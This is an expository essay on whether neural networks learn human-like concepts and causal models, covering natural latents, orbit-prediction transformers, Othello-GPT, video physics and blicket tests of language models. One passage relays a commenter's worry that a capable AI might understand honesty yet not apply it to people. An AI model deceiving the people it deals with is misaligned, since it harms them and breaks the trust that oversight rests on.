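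In the coin example, Bob might describe the coin by its shape and weight distribution and never think about its bias. Alice could still calculate the bias from his description.

The theorem also has an approximate version, which is the one that matters in practice. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it by asking whether most of the first thousand flips were heads. Someone who has seen only the second thousand has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Any latent variable that makes the halves independent must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, the same amount we have about a yes-or-no question when we are 98.4% sure of the answer. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

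The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it gives no method for finding it and no limit on how complicated it might be. Bob also may have no separate variable for Alice's concept. The light tunnel's red setting was a simple function of "overall brightness" and "green minus red", but a person looking for it would not have found it in either one alone.

The AI and the person must make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2, even if the AI knows far more about everything else. This could also be a problem for alignment, because people may most want help in areas where the AI predicts better than they do. In some cases, even a small difference in predictions can spoil the translation.

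### A proof that failed and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser form of redundancy, which requires only that once we know one part, the other adds almost no information about the latent variable. Suppose two alarms both go off whenever a room is hotter than 30°C. Given the temperature, the alarms are independent, and once we have heard one, we learn nothing more about the temperature from the other. But we can't determine the exact temperature from either alarm, so the strict condition fails.

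In this example, the obvious replacement, "above or below 30°C", does meet the strict condition. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published what they took to be a proof that some such replacement always exists, with only a moderate loss of accuracy. Alfred and Jeremy describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* how they found a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of study. In August 2026 Wentworth and Lorell added a new proof to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

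The translation theorem doesn't depend on either proof. But the new result, if correct, would make the theorem relevant to more systems, because the looser condition is easier to test for in data. It seems sensible to wait for outsiders to check the second proof, given what happened to the first.

### Is El Niño a natural latent?

It isn't one for the split that Chalupka and colleagues used, where X_1 is the wind map and X_2 is the temperature map. The wind alone would have to reveal whether there is an El Niño, but even under the most favourable winds, El Niño occurs only a quarter of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty.

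Splitting the maps by time looks more promising. Wentworth and Lorell mention systems in which one part of the state changes slowly while the rest is quickly scrambled. The slow part should be an approximate natural latent of the states at an earlier and a later time. El Niño usually lasts for months and storms for days, so maps taken a month apart might both show an El Niño and have little else in common. The 2016 study did not test this, and the seasons and other slow changes would complicate it.

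So whether a concept counts as natural can depend on how somebody divides up the observations.

### Scale, purpose and culture

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis also point out that the best summary depends on scale. Temperature is an excellent summary of what distant parts of a container have in common, but molecules about to collide have much more in common than their temperature. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that once the parts are fixed, the system determines the natural latent, up to relabelling. This seems right, but it leaves open whether different minds would choose similar parts. They have some reason to choose parts separated in space and time, since any physical agent has to predict one place or moment from another.

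How a learner groups things also depends on the purpose of the grouping. The El Niño algorithm grouped winds by the sea temperatures that went with them. If it had used rainfall in Australia, it might have grouped them differently. In the discussion of *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, one commenter worried that "chair" might not be a natural abstraction, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another mentioned studies suggesting that dogs sort objects more by size and texture, and people more by shape. If so, a dog and a person living in the same house can group the objects in it differently.

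Some concepts also include a value judgement. A commenter pointed out that calling something dishonest normally implies disapproval, which may be why people hesitate to call an ambush in wartime dishonest. Two cultures could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether to call it dishonest.

The best reply may be that an AI needs human concepts in order to predict humans. An alien with no use for chairs would still predict where people will sit more accurately if it learned what they call a chair. The same argument applies to culture and purpose, and it probably explains much of what language models have learned. But it guarantees only that the AI will learn a concept of what people judge to be honest, which brings back the problem of the person at the button.

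### Gases, dogs and honesty

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. Chalupka and colleagues similarly argue that a randomly chosen system would have no chance of strictly meeting the conditions for an interesting macro-variable, as they define it, so any science that uses macro-variables must assume that its system meets those conditions at least approximately.

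*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an anonymous post, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly discussing gases, coins, trees and dogs but rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness, although the alignment debate is largely about concepts of that kind. The post proposes test cases for the mathematics, including balls in general, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general, a particular dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. It doesn't work through any of them. A follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, explains why one would represent concepts with probabilities.

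Honesty, which one commenter wanted to add, shows how hard the last part of the list might be. Let X_1 and X_2 be two conversations with the same person. Redundancy would require being able to tell from either conversation alone whether the person is honest, but a good liar seems honest in most conversations. Combining many conversations into each part, as with the coin flips, helps only if the liar lies often enough. Someone who lies only when the stakes are high would look honest in any number of ordinary conversations. Mediation also fails because the conversations share the person's interests, mood and vocabulary as well. A latent variable that included those would no longer match the concept of honesty.

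The commenter who proposed honesty worried instead that a far more capable AI might have a good concept of honesty but not apply it to its dealings with people. Similarly, people who put out poisoned bait deceive ants but don't usually think of themselves as dishonest, because they don't regard ants as anyone they communicate with.

These concepts may still have natural latents, because someone might find a better way to divide up the observations. But the clearest successes so far are in physics, and that may not change for a while, because Wentworth proposes in *The Plan* to check the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. That is a reasonable place to start, though success with gases would be weak evidence that the mathematics also works for concepts like loyalty. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of one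 to ten people work on the topic full-time. It also lists other mathematical approaches, such as Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation".

### Do trained models share human concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs that concepts converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. Researchers find what look like human concepts inside neural networks. Different networks also seem to represent things in similar ways, and people have had some success merging them.

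All of these observations could also result from what the learners have in common. Babies have the same type of brain as the people who teach them to speak, and live in the same household. Neural networks mostly learn from photographs and text that people produced, so two networks may agree because their training data are alike. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. A stronger test would compare systems with different senses, goals and sources of data.

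The reason a model's concepts resemble human ones may not matter much for the AI systems of the next few years, since a model that learned human concepts from human writing still has them. The reason matters more for systems that learn mainly from their own experience, or that develop better theories than people have, because shared data would no longer keep their concepts similar to human ones.

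The theoretical results are also mixed. The LeJEPA theorem, by Klindt and colleagues, is a kind of convergence result, since any two networks that reach the optimum must agree up to a rotation. However, it holds only in worlds with Gaussian variables.

Experiments on language models suggest that the concepts are often present but not neatly separated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests tools that break a model's internal activity down into "features", using concepts that the researchers already knew. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When the researchers changed a single feature, they often affected several concepts at once, even under idealised conditions. Someone who judged the features only by what they correlate with would have thought them much cleaner than they were. This is the gap between seeing and doing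 again, inside the model. (Tests of whether a network's internal causes match those of a simpler model go under the name of causal abstraction.)

Another approach is to translate a language model's internal activity directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that learns to do this without examples of correct descriptions. If the descriptions proved complete and accurate, that would be good evidence that the model's concepts can be put into human terms. But a language model can easily produce fluent English that is inaccurate, so the descriptions need checking against what the model does.

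*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* expresses doubt that existing human languages are adequate for discussing the concepts that models learn. It proposes inventing words for these concepts and using them in conversation with the models. Peruvian fishermen did something similar when they named a warm current that arrived around Christmas "El Niño", the Christ child. They could point to the warm water and feel it, but people would need some other way to learn what a word refers to when the concept exists only inside a network.

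The translation theorem applies to a network only if its latent variables fully explain how the parts of its observations are related. A network may predict very well without meeting this condition. Testing it on a system whose law is already known helps show whether it has learned the variables behind its data.

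## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the underlying law

Planetary motion suits such a test because astronomers could predict it well before anyone could explain it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to forecast where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force,

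F = G m_1 m_2 / r²,

where m_1 and m_2 are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics as well. (A foundation model is a network that people train once on a large body of data and then adapt to other tasks.)

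### Ten million solar systems

The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced one week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the other half. They cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol, or token, so the network could handle positions the way a language model handles words.

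The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it learned to predict the next token. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

### The inductive-bias test

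Any learner that sees only a few examples has to fill in the gaps, and the way it tends to do so is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues use this to test for a world model. In Newton's mechanics, the future of an orbit depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had organised its knowledge around this state should easily pick up a new quantity that depends only on the state. The test works as follows:

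1. Invent a quantity that is a simple (linear) function of the state, and give its value at one point in each of 100 orbits.
2. Repeat this with other invented quantities until there are 100 small datasets.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Have all 100 copies predict their quantities for the same new orbits.
5. Take pairs of these orbits and measure how similar the copies' predictions are for the two members of each pair.
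6. Compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that learns from the same datasets but receives the true state as its input.

If the network relied on the state, it would make similar predictions for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle does. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### The force laws that came out

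The team also fine-tuned the network to predict force for the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, although an oracle with the true state predicted the forces well from the same examples.

They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit some numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five random samples and got five different formulas. One was

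F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m_1)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all and can never vary by more than a factor of two. The real force on a planet changes by a factor of nearly 20,000 between the smallest and largest orbits in the simulation. Another formula was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1). With the oracle's predictions, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, and scattered predictions tend to give strange ones, so we can't assume the five formulas describe what the network computes. They do show that its predictions didn't follow one simple law.

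Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". In the published example, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's distance from the sun, so by the inverse-square law the force should rise by about 11%. Anyone who recognised this law could calculate all the missing values from one known value.

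Most of the models' predictions were poor. Such models can easily state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

### Why a good predictor can miss the mechanism

In training, the orbit network was scored only on predicting what comes next. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and someone records its position 12 times per orbit, so that it turns 30 degrees between records. Its next position follows exactly from the last two:

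next = 1.732 × current − previous.

The rule works for each coordinate separately. If the planet was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.866, 0.5), the rule correctly predicts (0.5, 0.866) as its next position. For a planet that turns through a different angle between records, only the number 1.732 changes, and a network can estimate it from earlier positions. The rule contains no masses or gravity. It would even be wrong as physics, because it describes a weight on a spring, and a spring pulls harder as the distance grows.

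The rule predicts wrongly when somebody intervenes. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, the Earth would swing in to about a third of its present distance and back out again, and a year would last about 140 days. The rule would still predict the old circular orbit. Training never penalises this mistake because no sun in the data changes its mass.

A predictor may also merge situations that allow the same next steps. Vafa and colleagues include a simpler world in which a walker starts at the left end of a corridor of five squares and can step left, stay or step right. Every move is legal on the three middle squares, so a network that only has to predict a legal next move can treat those squares alike.

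To test for this, the team gave each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and checked whether they gave the same label to walks that ended on the same square, such as "right, right" and "right, left, right, right", which both end on the third square. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 at treating the same square consistently and 0.68 at telling different squares apart. Yet its top choice for the next move had always been legal. It was somewhat worse at telling squares apart when they allowed the same moves, which fits the idea of merging but explains only part of the low score.

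No network could have learned a planet's mass from these orbits, although the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a given sun, and the main simulation left out the planets' pull on one another.

Missing information can't explain the whole failure, because the test design allows for it in several ways. For the planets in our solar system, the team scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the larger force test, they gave the network two labelled points from every system it was tested on. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies that visibly move around each other, so that the masses do affect the positions. Its predictions gave the formula F ∝ m_1/e^r, which falls with distance but is still far from Newton's law.

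### Othello and the hidden board

Other experiments have found that sequence models do form and use an internal state. The best known concerns Othello, a board game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. Captured discs change colour, so one move can alter many squares, and whether the next move is legal may depend on discs all over the board.

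In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses, the training data included neither the rules nor the board. But the network learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict what is on each square from the network's internal activity. The probe could largely reconstruct the board.

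A probe alone can't show that the network uses the board, so the researchers ran a do(X = x) experiment inside the network. They altered its internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on some square, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" for the player about to move, instead of black or white. The information was there either way, but people had first looked for it in their own terms. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work indicates that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeats the experiment with seven language models and reports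 that all of them learned the board layout.

Vafa and colleagues are more skeptical. When they fine-tuned networks to predict the board, the networks often got discs wrong, but the board they predicted frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. They also cite a 2024 analysis that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules for particular situations.

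But some of their own results suggest otherwise. They trained transformers to report which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. So the network had learned a good deal of usable information about the board by predicting moves, even if it hadn't learned to represent the board exactly.

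### A street map that seemed to be missing

In a 2024 study also led by Vafa, a transformer learned to predict the turns of simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. It chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the map Vafa's team drew from its routes was full of streets that don't exist. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of the same network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) and came to a different conclusion. They found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every one of about 4,500 intersections. They could also "teleport" the taxi by changing its position, as represented inside the network, to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move reached the destination in at least one trial. Streets were harder to recover, but when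 they supplied an intersection and a move, the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets.

The network produced bad routes mostly because it failed to track the taxi's position. Training rides started about nine moves from their destination, but rides in the 2024 test typically started 32 moves away. On long rides, when the taxi was far from its destination, the signal for its position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could override it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, illegal moves became much less likely.

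They also found that intersections with the same legal moves had similar patterns of activity. Vafa and colleagues reported the same grouping, but here it didn't mean that the network had merged the intersections. The similarity made the network more robust, because when it mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at the wrong one was often legal at the real one too.

The taxi study shows that bad behaviour is weak evidence that a network lacks a world model, which is a reason for caution about the orbit experiment too. But one can predict an orbit without calculating a force, whereas it is hard to name legal moves in Othello without working out most of the board, or legal turns in Manhattan without knowing the streets. The successes with Othello and Manhattan also depended on researchers knowing what to look for, since they had the game's rules and the street map to check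 against.

### Changing the encoding and the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) re-examined the orbit experiment and attributed part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn which bins are neighbours.

In the original network, a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Despite this seemingly high R², the recovered points of a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately will have trouble with a law that depends on 1/r².

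One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions. These errors often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the best settings for each method, plain numbers then gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

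Even so, whether the network represented forces depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how well a linear probe could read each quantity from the network.

| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in long predictions | Higher | Lower |

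With a long history, the network can fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and extend it, as Kepler did. It can't do that reliably from only two positions, so it has to compute how the planet's velocity is changing, which the force determines.

This is good evidence that the design of the network affects which account of the orbit it learns, but weaker evidence that a transformer can discover Newton's law. In these simulations every planet orbits the same sun, so the force per unit of planet mass depends only on the planet's position. The original data had suns of many different masses, and inferring a sun's mass requires at least three positions. The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. They measured force with probes, which, as they acknowledge, can detect only what someone has thought to look for. They did not repeat the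 inductive-bias test or extract a formula.

Researchers have recovered the law itself by making stronger assumptions. Pablo Lemos and colleagues, whose work Vafa and colleagues mention, built Newton's laws of motion into a graph neural network, which represents bodies and the links between them. They trained the network on the orbits of the real solar system, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation. *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, a follow-up to the work of Liu and colleagues, gives the transformer additional input from a graph network.

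A transformer trained on a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator (a model of a weight on a spring), seems to have learned, without being taught, a method that physicists use. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, reports that the network's internal activity contained a matrix exponential, a standard tool for calculating where such a system will be later, and that the network used it to make its predictions.

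*Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post by Liu, argues that the orbit network has a valid world model, but it is Kepler's instead of Newton's. People can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any equations, and several models can suit a single task equally well. This is a fair defence of the network as a predictor, but Newton's model is better for working out what would happen if the sun's mass changed.

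### Physics in generated video

Video models learn from far more varied data, and developers increasingly use them to simulate the world. *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models by having them generate counterparts to real videos of clear physical processes. Experts then marked and explained anything physically wrong. They found at least one error in 83.3% of the generated videos with a third-person view and 93.5% of those with a first-person view.

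These figures count a video as faulty however small its error, so they don't measure how inaccurate the models' physics is overall. The taxi study also suggests that a model may represent a scene correctly and still make mistakes when generating it. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) relies less on human judgement. It measures quantities such as positions and angles in generated videos and checks them against physical laws. Across eight models and 40 tasks, it reports a gap between the videos' smoothness and their performance on the physical tests.

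*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) looks inside the models instead, and comes closest to the question about orbits. Two cabinet doors can swing open in nearly the same way even if one is much stiffer and takes more force. The researchers tried to read the contact force from the internal activity of various video and robot models, but could explain at most 17% of its variation. Fine-tuning one of the models on measured forces improved the result, and the improvement carried over to a second dataset. This suggests that learning from ordinary video hardly required the models to represent force, or that the video contained too little information for them to do so.

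### How much depends on the setup

The orbit network probably failed so badly in large part because of particular design choices. The bins made distances hard to learn, and the long context favored ellipses. The type of network matters too. In the corridor test, an LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The orbit network also had only one kind of task to learn. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, because Newton's laws also apply to chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse doesn't help.

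Even with better engineering, predicting orbits and learning the mechanism behind them would remain different objectives. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the network with the clearest representation of force made worse long-range predictions than the one that fitted ellipses, so anyone choosing between them on accuracy would have picked the network that fitted ellipses.

More varied data can help with a hidden variable only if the variable affects something in the data. In the 1840s astronomers worked out where to look for Neptune from its pull on Uranus. That would have been impossible in the main orbit simulation, where planets don't pull on one another. A predictor could match the observations there perfectly without representing a planet's mass, just as it could in Wentworth's example without representing the killing that nobody reports.

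## A box that lights up: language models finding causes by experiment

The orbit network could only learn from observations of its planets. A learner that can also act on a system has an advantage because it can test its guesses. Psychologists have long studied how young children do this using a blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Nobody can recognise a blicket by sight, so the only way to identify one is to see what happens when objects are placed on the box. Researchers have given text versions of this task to language models.

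### Children, adults and the box

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the box in 2000. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes an early study in which young children saw one of two sequences with objects A and B. The table shows how often the box lit up.

| Sequence | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Children's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | Only A is a blicket |
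| Two causes | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tried | Both are blickets |

In both sequences, the box lit up two of the three times B was on it. A child who only counted how often B and the light went together would give the same answer about B both times. The children gave different answers, apparently because A already explained the light whenever both were on the box. According to *Investigating the development of causal inference*, most children can make this kind of inference by 19 months.

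The box can also follow either an OR rule, where any blicket is enough to light it, or an AND rule, where all the blickets have to be on it together. In a 2014 study led by Christopher Lucas, people first saw evidence for one of the rules and then watched three new objects, A, B and C, being tested. Neither A nor B lit the box alone, A and C lit it together, and nobody tried C alone. Under the OR rule only C is a blicket, but under the AND rule A is one too, so whether people think A is a blicket shows which rule they have learned.

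Gopnik writes in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that children and adults both started out thinking the AND rule was less likely, and were equally good at learning the OR rule. But children were substantially better at accepting the AND rule when the evidence supported it. Her team found the same pattern with low-income families in Peru.

Adults are better at finding causes when they can choose the tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults an online box with four objects. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests picked out exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests. In a third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, only 12% did.

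Even the adults who chose their own tests needed more under the AND rule, 9.6 on average against 6.4. Samiei and colleagues suggest that an AND rule takes more evidence to identify, but this seems to be true mainly for people who begin by testing single objects. With four objects, at least one of them a blicket, there are 15 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so there are 30 possible explanations. Suppose two objects are blickets and someone tests all four one at a time. This leaves one explanation under the OR rule, but under the AND rule the box never lights and 11 explanations remain. If the person instead leaves out one object at a time and puts the other three on the box, the AND rule leaves one explanation and the OR rule leaves 11.

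Children who played freely with the box in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) showed less of a difference, averaging about 12.4 actions under either rule.

### Language models at the box

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game. The model reads that it is in a room with a machine and four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. It can make up to 32 moves, such as putting object 3 on the machine, and learns after each move whether the light is on. It then answers true-or-false questions about which objects are blickets. The models tested included GPT-4o, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and smaller ones such as QwQ and Gemma 3.

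The models reliably found the blickets under the OR rule but struggled under the AND rule, and they did worse with more objects. Different prompt styles didn't remove the bias toward the OR rule.

One reason was their choice of tests. With eight objects there are 512 possible explanations. GPT-4o's tests left an average of less than one wrong explanation under the OR rule but about 39 under the AND rule. Under the AND rule, DeepSeek-R1 ruled out no more explanations than a program that moved at random. The AND rule isn't inherently harder to test, since a program that always made the most informative move needed slightly fewer moves under AND (12.7 on average) than under OR (14.6).

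The models also misread their results. In one game where objects 5 and 7 were the blickets, DeepSeek-R1 added objects one by one until the box lit up at object 7, and concluded that only object 7 mattered. In another, GPT-4o cited a test in which a single object had lit the box, although no single object ever had. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the Lucas study in text, the models answered more like adults than like children. The researchers suspect that the models picked up this tendency from human writing, but they didn't test this.

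Their remedy is to have the model write many possible rules as short computer programs. Ordinary code deletes the rules that contradict the results so far, and the model then has to choose a move that would disprove some of the rest. With enough rules to start from, the model did as well under AND as under OR. But the instructions limited it to rules that need one blicket or all of them, so it didn't have to think of the AND rule itself.

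Samiei and colleagues tested newer models on four objects, two of which were blickets. The table shows how often each model found both the rule and the right objects.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
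| DeepSeek, reasoning version | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek, chat version | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every model still did better under the OR rule, but the difference was small for GPT-5, which beat the average adult under the AND rule. Samiei and colleagues also report that even strong models remain below the top human performers. This comparison means little, because the paper defines top performers as people who got everything right.

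In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard task every time under both rules, though the prompt told it what the two possible rules were. The researchers then made the task harder by changing the rule without warning after the third success. The plain model, without the software they had built to help it, got the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of the 14 failures, it stopped right after the third success, before it could have seen any sign of the change. It had more trouble when the new rule needed three objects together. When the right combination lit the box only 70% of the time, the plain model and the assisted versions all succeeded in roughly three quarters of games.

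### Repeating causes or finding them

A language model could learn what people have written about causes and repeat it. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that language models do only this. People have already run the experiments and written down the results, so text contains sentences such as "soaking the ground doesn't make it rain". Zečević and colleagues describe such text as coming from a "meta" causal model, whose variables include causal facts about other models. A network that has learned which of these facts go with which words can correctly answer a question about an intervention using only correlations. The paper also reports that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

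Language models clearly repeat some causal links from memory. Researchers often test causal discovery on a small textbook network called Asia, which links smoking and a visit to Asia to lung disease. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano could list Asia's arrows almost perfectly from memory, but got only two right for a network with 15 arrows. A high score on Asia is therefore poor evidence that a model can discover causes.

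The other route is to learn how to experiment. Suppose a model reads the records of a thousand blicket games, each with different blickets. Knowing that object 3 was a blicket in one game doesn't help in the next, but leaving out one object at a time is a good method for any box with an AND rule. The model never acted during training, but it read what happened when somebody else did. If it is free to act on a new box, it can use the method to find out which objects are blickets.

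*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, argues that this can work and finds that explanations in words are particularly helpful. The systems it studies learn passively but can interact once training is over, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that passive data leave some questions about interventions open. Lampinen and colleagues still expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

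*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second route. The study used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they try other triples to find it. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will never discover that any increasing numbers fit. All 11 language models in the study favoured such confirming tests. Advising them to try a triple that was opposite in some respect raised their average success rate from about 32% to 41%.

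The researchers then fine-tuned two models on transcripts of number games in which the same models had followed this advice. Afterwards the models did better at the blicket task without the advice in the prompt, though not as well as with it. So a way of testing can carry over from transcripts of one problem to a different problem. Since the models learned from their own transcripts, the training may have made an existing skill a habit instead of teaching a new one.

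Telling the two routes apart requires a system whose causes nobody has written about. The blicket game partly qualifies because the computer chooses the blickets at random, so GPT-5 can't have remembered the answer in 22 of 24 games. But it may have remembered the experiment, since articles about blickets go back decades. Samiei and colleagues called the objects "nexioms" to make the task less familiar, but a model might easily recognize it anyway. A game whose rule changes halfway through is a better test because the usual procedure stops working.

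Another test would keep familiar variable names but change the causal links between them, for example in a simulated town where slipping causes rain. A model that relies on its experiments would report this link, while one that repeats text would answer that rain causes slipping. The preference for OR rules suggests that many models do some of both, running tests but interpreting the results according to what is usual.

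Withholding information is a less conclusive test of whether a model is recalling a memorised network. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model drew worse networks when it received only the variables' names or only their descriptions. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the model wasn't recalling the networks, but less information would also make a memorised network harder to recognise. And for one standard network, Alarm, the average number of errors rose only from 41.8 with full information to 43.8 with names alone.

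### Where memory can't help

Results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. In 2022 GPT-3 correctly answered a question about a blicket, but the prompt had already stated what each object did when placed alone on the machine. In 2023 Google's LaMDA did very badly on several blicket tasks, and *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) suggested that such learning might require exploring the world for oneself. Alderete and colleagues recount that 17 models, including GPT-4, performed near chance on Corr2Cause, a 2024 test of inferring causal relations from statements about correlations.

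Variable names still affect how well more recent models perform. *LLM-ACES* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-32B had to find the equations behind numerical data. The task became significantly harder when labels such as x_0 and x_1 replaced the meaningful names, although the numbers were the same.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new causal model at random for each test, so language models can't answer from memory. With six variables and only passive data, GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting solved 92% of the problems, but its F1 score for the causal arrows was only 0.471. This resembles the planetary orbits example, where a network could predict well without learning the law. Some of the gap may come from the data, since passive data often don't determine an arrow's direction. The models recovered the causal structure better when they could combine observation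 with interventions, but even strong models struggled with interventions alone. They often stopped too early, and making them check their answers against the evidence helped.

The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) also uses artificial systems and limits how many interventions a model can make. The table shows F1 scores for arrows, which count as correct only if their direction is right.

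| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PC algorithm, plus a simple rule for choosing interventions | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% |
| Random network | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% |

The language models drew too many arrows, while the PC algorithm drew fewer but was right more often. Giving the models statistical tools often made them decline to answer instead of choosing better experiments. Deb and colleagues describe these results as a test of the benchmark more than a judgment of the models, partly because the networks had so many arrows that guessing scored well.

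GPT-5 nearly mastered the blicket box, while a later version did no better than guessing on the newer benchmark. But the blicket box is a much easier problem. Each test gives a definite answer, and everyone knows in advance that the objects affect the light and not the other way round. In the newer benchmark, the data are noisy and any variable might affect any other. Just six variables allow about 3.8 million loop-free networks, compared with 30 explanations for a box with four objects.

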